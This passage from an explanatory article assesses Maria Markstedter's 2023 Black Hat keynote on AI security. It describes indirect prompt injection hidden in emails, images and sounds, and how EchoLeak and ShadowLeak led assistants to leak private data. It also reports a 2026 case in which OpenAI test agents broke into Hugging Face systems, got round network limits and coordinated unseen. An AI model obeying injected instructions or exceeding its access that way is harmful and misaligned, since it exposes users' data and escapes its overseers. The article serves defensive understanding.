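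Her main comparison was with the first iPhone. SC Media reported that she recalled everything on it running as root, with full control of the device, so an attacker needed to take over only one program. It also lacked exploit mitigations and sandboxes, which confine each program to its own part of the system. Businesses adopted the phone anyway. Hobbyists kept breaking Apple's restrictions, Apple kept adding defences, and companies gradually came to value security.

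The comparison comes naturally to someone who teaches exploit mitigations, and it is good evidence that people will adopt an insecure product if it is useful enough. It is a weaker guide to what happens next, because Apple could draw on defences that already existed on other computers. Markstedter acknowledged the difference when she told the audience that AI had brought problems "for which we just don't have any solutions".

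Reddy and Gujral (2025) give one reason for this in *EchoLeak*. A conventional program can require a date to follow a set format and reject anything else. A language model accepts ordinary prose, any of which might work as an instruction, so a filter has no fixed format to enforce.

### From chatbots to agents

Some businesses had banned ChatGPT because employees might disclose confidential material to an outside company by pasting it into the chatbot. Markstedter argued that these businesses were not rejecting AI but wanted control over their data. Cloud companies had begun to rent out models that customers could build into their own products and systems.

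Markstedter said businesses really wanted autonomous agents, a "super-smart workforce" that works at all hours without a salary. An AI agent acts through software tools and accounts, with some independence from its user. An agent with a browser and a payment card can book a flight instead of just explaining how, as a chatbot would. Her example was ACT-1, a model the start-up Adept was developing to operate a web browser and other software.

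An agent of this kind needs both private information, such as a company's files and email, and outside material, such as websites and messages from strangers. Markstedter was concerned about combining the two. She compared an agent to a person who believes and acts on whatever they read on the internet. For instance, an agent asked to solve a security problem might download malicious code in the process.

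The attack she had in mind is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. *Walking the Embedding Space*, a 2026 paper on stealing stored data from AI systems, credits the idea to Greshake and colleagues, whose work appeared in February 2023.

Her point about identity and access management, the controls that establish who is using a system and what that person may open, follows from the attack. Suppose an employee is allowed to read the company's contracts and gives an agent the same rights. A stranger then sends an email telling the agent to collect the contracts and pass them on. If the agent does so, every access check succeeds, because the checks confirm that the account is valid but not who gave the agent its instructions.

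Agents are also "non-deterministic", in her word, because the same request can lead to different actions each time. This unpredictability makes it much harder to write a threat model, which describes who might attack a system, how and why. She added that companies should protect the model's own data as carefully as any other sensitive data.

### Instructions in images and sounds

Markstedter expected the problem to get worse with multimodal models, which handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound. Each additional kind gives an attacker another place to hide something. She cited a paper published the month before her keynote as evidence.

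In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) altered pictures and recordings so that they carried instructions for a chatbot. In some examples, when an unsuspecting user asked about the file, the chatbot replied with text the attacker had chosen, such as a message directing the user to a malicious website. In others, it followed the attacker's instruction for the rest of the conversation. One altered picture made it talk like a pirate. The chatbot could still answer questions about what was in the picture.

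These experiments were limited. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested two fairly simple open-source chatbots, LLaVA and PandaGPT, and gave the attacker full access to their inner workings. They presented a handful of examples and no success rates. They did not try to make the alterations invisible, and in the second kind of attack the user could see the planted instruction in the chatbot's first reply. They did not test any agents, so Markstedter's warning that an agent might process a malicious email attachment with no person involved was her own extrapolation from the paper.

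In October 2026, *Walking the Embedding Space* described hiding instructions in images as an established line of work and did not present the method as its own invention. It also noted that the usual defences against prompt injection examine text but ignore the pixels of an accompanying image, which is close to the gap Markstedter had described three years earlier.

### The email prediction

Markstedter told the Black Hat audience that the industry had spent years teaching people not to click on suspicious attachments and would now have to worry about agents opening them. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a similar problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and files, and named the flaw EchoLeak.

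The attacker only had to send the employee an email containing disguised instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and leak confidential information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5.

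EchoLeak is good evidence for the central part of her argument, because a system with access to private data read a stranger's message and acted on it. But the instructions were in text, not in an image or a sound. Markstedter had also predicted that agents would make "data infiltration" (she probably said or meant exfiltration, the theft of data) "rather trivial". EchoLeak was not trivial, because Aim Security had to get past several separate defences, including a filter designed to catch this kind of attack.

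Copilot was also much less autonomous than the agents in her talk. It waited for a question and could not send an email on its own. A second case, ShadowLeak, came closer to her scenario. It involved ChatGPT's Deep Research, which carries out long research tasks and in this case had access to a user's Gmail account and the web. A crafted email could direct Deep Research to find private information in the inbox and send it to the attacker. Because the data left from OpenAI's servers, an employer monitoring its own computers might not have detected the theft. As in the Copilot case, researchers found the flaw and there were no known victims. OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025.

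### Two options for businesses

Towards the end of the keynote, Markstedter said the security profession could either show that autonomous agents with access to everything were "way too risky", or accept that they were coming and find ways to make them safe. She clearly expected the second. She said people might argue that agents should stay subservient to humans, but "the usefulness of the systems will be bound to the ability to be autonomous".

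That premise is only partly right. By mid-2024 more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot, according to Reddy and Gujral, although it acted only when an employee asked it to. These customers evidently found an assistant useful even with little autonomy. EchoLeak also shows that limiting a system's autonomy does not remove the danger if it can still read both secrets and messages from strangers. But she was right that businesses would want more than an assistant. By October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was writing that companies were giving AI systems their most sensitive data and letting them take "mission-critical actions".

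Her choice also leaves room for a compromise, since an agent can be useful without having access to everything. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, recommended a similar approach, writing that companies need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He advised them to treat AI models like powerful employees, who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence even if they mean no harm. He said a company should decide for itself what a model can access, record its actions where the model cannot alter them, and ensure that an authorised person can stop it mid-task. These controls should sit outside the model so that a compromised model cannot switch them off.

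Nadella, who heads the company Markstedter had named as the leader of the AI race, gave advice that supports her emphasis on identity and access. But she called for a rethink of the basic concepts, while he argued that businesses already have decades of practice in managing insiders and traced one of his principles to the 1970s. In the contracts example, his approach would give the agent access only to the contracts it needs for a task and block it from sending them outside. Neither measure requires a new idea, but someone has to work out the right limits for each task, and tight limits make the agent less useful.

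An incident in 2026 exposed a danger that reports of her keynote had given much less attention. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*. OpenAI staff discussed the episode at Black Hat that year. The research firm Forrester reported that the agents had received very difficult and sometimes impossible tasks and looked for shortcuts. They had no direct internet connection but found a route through another internal system, which they also used as a message board to help one another. None of this set off an alert, and OpenAI reconstructed it afterwards from logs.

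Markstedter's threat model dealt mainly with attackers who feed an agent bad information. No outsider had misled these agents, so stopping such attackers would not have prevented what happened. Her more general question about agents' results, "How do we know if these outcomes can be trusted?", is more relevant here.

### Reverse engineering an AI model

Drawing on her earlier career, Markstedter asked security researchers to build AI equivalents of Ghidra, IDA and Hex-Rays, which are disassemblers and decompilers of the kind her book *Blue Fox* covers. She also recommended following work on "explainable AI", which tries to show why a model produced a particular result.

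She developed the idea in early 2024 at Dynatrace Perform, the software-monitoring company's conference in Las Vegas. Benedict Collins reported in TechRadar's *The security implications of AI integration* that she drew on her frustration with the lack of resources when she was learning to reverse-engineer Arm processors. She argued that security teams now faced a similar shortage with AI. "You can't find vulnerabilities in a system that you don't fully understand," she told the audience, and she said security teams needed to work more closely with data scientists.

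That is too strong as a description of how people find flaws. Aim Security found EchoLeak without a full explanation of how Copilot's language model worked. It needed to know what Copilot could read, what its filters missed and how its answers were displayed. Understanding the model matters more for judging whether a fix has removed a weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

The comparison with Arm software also has a limit. In a compiled Arm program, every instruction has a fixed meaning that an analyst can look up in Arm's manual. A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights, that training gradually adjusts. No manual lists what each weight does, and there was never any source code to recover. Someone with a complete copy of the model can run every calculation in it and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another.

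Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, had pursued something like her goal for years, and two leading teams have since narrowed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team there had aimed to break models into understandable parts and describe how those parts work together, but it now concentrates more on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

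Lindsey's reasons make Markstedter's proposal look more useful, even though a complete version seems further off. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who only read a model's output may miss more. Anthropic also needs to investigate bad behaviour after it happens, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Malware analysts do much the same. Few read every instruction in a malicious program, because they usually want to know something specific, such as what it steals or where it sends the data. Tools for answering such questions about AI models would meet much of the need Markstedter described.

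### Reception and later work

Published reactions to the keynote were favourable. In *Black Hat USA 2023*, a Forrester analyst listed it among the firm's favourite sessions. Michael Cocanower, who runs a security company for investment advisers, called autonomous AI the scariest prospect in the talk. In *What Recent BlackHat USA Keynotes Can Tell Us About the Future* (2023), he wondered how a business would know that an AI worker had not installed malware while trying to solve a problem.

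Joseph Carson, of the security company Delinea, took up her point about access in SC Media's *Observations from Black Hat 2023*. He asked whether companies should apply the principle of least privilege to agents, giving each one only the access it needs. None of these writers tested her claims, and some had an interest in the subject or the event. Delinea sells access controls, and Gately's employer, Channel Futures, had the same parent company as Black Hat.

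Markstedter had also told her audience that the security industry had grown with every major change in technology, and that there was "a lot of money" in solving the problems AI had created. She thought colleagues who knew how to use AI could replace other security professionals, though AI itself might not. At the same session, Perri Adams of DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a two-year competition to develop AI tools for security.

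Markstedter also predicted that more AI applications would run directly on phones. Most phones have Arm processors, so this is the most obvious overlap between her work on Arm security and AI security, but she does not appear to have published research on it.

By spring 2025, Markstedter's profile at the agency All American Entertainment listed AI application security among her specialities, alongside Arm. The agency estimated her fee at $50,000 to $100,000 a talk. No talk, paper or tool on AI by her from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. She may have advised clients on AI or spoken about it at private events, but her public posts after the keynote are mostly about Arm, her books and her training courses.
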